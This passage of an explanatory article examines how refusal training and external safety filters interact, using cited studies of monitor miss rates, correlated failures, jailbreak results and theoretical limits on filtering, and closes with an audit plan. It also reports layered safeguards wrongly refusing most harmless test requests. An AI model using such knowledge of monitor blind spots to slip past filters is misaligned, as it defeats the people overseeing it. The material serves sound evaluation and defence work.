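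Blocks can distort published comparisons in the same way. In January 2025, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) compared a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini with the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 on 1,260 unsafe prompts. The researchers confirmed 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini (1.2 percent) and 151 from R1 (12 percent), and concluded that R1 was much less safe. But OpenAI's service had rejected 565 of the prompts with a policy violation message, apparently before o3-mini processed them, and the researchers counted every rejection as a safe result. They ran R1 on their own server, without DeepSeek's filter.

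Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that they tested OpenAI's whole service rather than the model alone. Their figures say surprisingly little about o3-mini's training. If the model would have handled all 565 rejected prompts safely, its own failure rate was 1.2 percent. If it would have given an unsafe answer to every one, the rate was

(15 + 565) / 1,260 = 46%

The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, but the test cannot show exactly what it is. Leaving out the rejected prompts gives a rate of 2.2 percent, but only for prompts that the filter let through, which were probably less dangerous on average.

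DeepSeek's comparison with its competitors has a similar weakness. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results for R1 with and without the filter, but treats its figures for Claude, o1 and GPT-4o as covering each company's model and outside controls together. R1's unfiltered rate of 25.2 percent therefore can't be compared directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 10.7 percent. DeepSeek also found that o1 rejected about half of the questions and attributed this to a strict filter, but that was a guess, since trained refusals could have produced the same result.

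### When two layers multiply

If a model fails on 10 percent of harmful requests and the filter misses 10 percent of those failures, then 1 percent of the requests end with a harmful answer getting through:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

This calculation is correct only if the 10 percent miss rate was measured on the model's own failures. A filter's published miss rate is usually measured on a general collection of harmful text. A filter could catch 90 percent of that collection and still miss every harmful answer this model gives, in which case the full 10 percent would get through.

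Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If two layers fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the same requests, then

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

How often both layers fail on the same request depends on ρ, the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both layers fail on exactly the same requests. If each layer fails on 10 percent of requests, both fail on 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent, so even a weak correlation of 0.2 raises the combined failure rate from 1 to 2.8 percent.

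Similar layers tend to fail on the same inputs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but both missed it 5.2 percent of the time, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. A set of fixed rules combined with one judge missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. The rules matched patterns in the text without using a language model, so they probably failed for different reasons than the judge did. However, the test did not include attackers who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them.

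Yang also found that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the actions by itself but caught a few that the judges had missed.

For a chatbot, the most important overlap is between the trained model and its filter. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on 647 harmful requests, each worded in three ways, from indirect to blunt. Given each blunt request eight times, the model answered only 12 of the 647 at least once. Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, flagged 94 percent of the blunt requests. At that rate, it would have missed fewer than one of those 12, but it missed six.

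Twelve requests are a tiny sample, but the rest of the study showed the same pattern. At every level of bluntness, all seven monitors caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. One filter initially caught 24 percent of the indirect requests that the model answered. After training on harmful and harmless requests, each worded several ways, it caught 89 percent. These monitors read the request or the model's internal activity. A filter that reads the answer may do better, because an answer can be explicit even when the request was not.

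The counts from Hu and colleagues, who used human ratings, show a similar overlap. Their input filter missed 6 percent of all harmful questions but at least 19 percent (7 of 37) of those that drew a harmful answer. The minimum is 7 because 16 harmful answers followed questions that the filter let through, and at most 9 of those questions were harmless.

Their input and output filters, on the other hand, came close to multiplying. Of the 46 harmful answers, 16 would have got past the input filter and 30 past the output filter. Independent misses would have let through

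46 × (16/46) × (30/46) ≈ 10

and the actual number was 12. Both filters were the same program, so giving it different text to read seems to have been enough to make its errors nearly independent, though the numbers are small.

Two layers that fail on the same requests do not necessarily share a flaw, because some requests are harder for any safeguard to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack several times on an older open model with no safeguards. The runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. When they added seven safeguards, no pair had a correlation clearly above that level. One guard model provided most of the protection, and five of the other six made little measurable difference. Based on separate tests of each safeguard, the full set was expected to wrongly refuse 60 percent of harmless test requests, but it refused 83 percent.

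### Why DeepSeek's filter has two miss rates

DeepSeek's results make it possible to calculate how often the filter missed R1's own failures:

share left = unsafe answers with the filter / unsafe answers without it

Plain questions: 8.5 / 25.2 = 34%

Jailbreaks: 4.3 / 85.9 = 5%

The same filter thus missed about a third of R1's unsafe answers to plain questions but only a twentieth of those to jailbreaks. Multiplying the miss rate on plain questions by R1's failure rate under jailbreaks would predict that 29 percent of the answers to jailbreaks would still be unsafe after filtering, almost seven times the actual figure.

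The most likely reason is that the two tests produced different kinds of failure. When asked plainly, R1 answered many of the obviously dangerous questions safely, so its unsafe answers were probably harder to recognize. V3, which reviews the answers, was trained from the same base model and may share some of R1's weaknesses. Jailbreaks made R1 fail on the obvious questions too, and those answers are easier for a reviewer to catch. The jailbreak templates may also have made the review stricter, since DeepSeek instructs V3 to look for signs of manipulation.

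The results by subject fit this explanation. These figures are for plain questions:

| Subject | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 19.7% | 9.1% | 46% |
| Moral and ethical issues | 16.9% | 6.9% | 41% |
| Harmful behavior | 32.5% | 13.0% | 40% |
| Illegal and criminal behavior | 28.9% | 6.6% | 23% |

A question about making drugs probably contains a word on DeepSeek's keyword list, but a question that invites a stereotype may not, in which case V3 never reviews the answer.

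All of these results count a retracted answer as a rejection, even if the user had time to read it. If the chatbot displayed each answer as R1 wrote it, users could have seen as many unsafe answers as with no filter.

### Should safety be in the model or around it?

The disagreement over withdrawals is part of a wider dispute about where safeguards belong. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the information it needs to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email may look like an ordinary message asking someone to open an attachment. The model never sees the attachment, which is the malicious part, so the only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They apply the argument mainly to misuse and make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated images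 of child sexual abuse. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse should be outside the model.

The argument applies to output filters as well, because a filter that checks the email has no access to the attachment either. For requests of this kind, training and filtering fail together because both lack the same fact, and a second filter of the same sort would hardly help. The outside defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, act where the attack arrives. A company can also review an account's whole history afterward, which they consider far easier than building safety into the model.

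Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, so blanket rules are unhelpful. The evidence on chatbots supports this more modest position, since training and filters have different strengths.

Developers can also combine safeguards inside the model. *Deep Ignorance* tested removing dangerous material from a model's training data and adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. The combination resisted some attacks better than data removal alone. Safeguards inside the model matter most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot force anyone to run a filter.

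There are theoretical limits to what an outside filter can guarantee. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. A filter therefore cannot correctly separate all harmful programs from all harmless ones. The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is hard in practice too. The paper also shows that a filter cannot judge the meaning of text disguised in a way only the user can reverse.

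Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can combine several answers that are harmless separately into something harmful. This problem affects training as much as filtering, because a well-trained model would give each of those answers and a good filter would let each one through. They therefore recommend treating the matter as a computer security problem, with controls on who has access and monitoring of how people use the model.

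In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some possible language models, no input filter can tell dangerous prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof relies on common assumptions from cryptography and uses instructions that take so much computing to uncover that the model can find them but the filter can't. They prove a related result for output filters, even ones that use more computing than the model, in cases where the harm is hard to recognize from the text. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe.

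The proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that filters are useless. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, and their theorems do not estimate how often a filter would fail with an actual chatbot. Their main result assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it does not directly cover probes that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic's classifiers could not guarantee safety, but they stopped most of the jailbreaks in the company's automated tests.

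Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely on both layers, and DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 to the public to add a filter like its own. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives results for the model without filters. Publishing separate results for the model and the complete service is a good answer to the charge of a cover-up, because outsiders can then see how much the filter hides.

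### What an audit should measure

An auditor can investigate that charge directly by sending the same requests through the system with the filters on and off. For a closed model, this requires the company's cooperation, such as the special variants that OpenAI gave SecureBio. The audit should cover the following:

- The model alone. Switch off every filter, ask each question several times, and report the worst subjects as well as the average.
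- The filter alone. Test it on harmful answers written by this model, as well as on a general collection. This takes a large test: a model that fails on 1 percent of requests produces only about 100 harmful answers from 10,000 requests. If the filter misses 10 of those, the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 5.5 to 17.4 percent.
- Both layers together. Use the same requests, and count refusals, blocks, halts, withdrawals and missed harmful answers separately. Repeat the test when either layer changes, because a new model may fail on different requests.
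- The text seen before removal. For every halt and withdrawal, record how much text appeared on the screen, how long it stayed there, and how much reached the user's device.
- False alarms. Run the complete service on ordinary traffic, have people rate a sample of the stopped answers, and report how many harmless answers users lose for each harmful one the filter catches.
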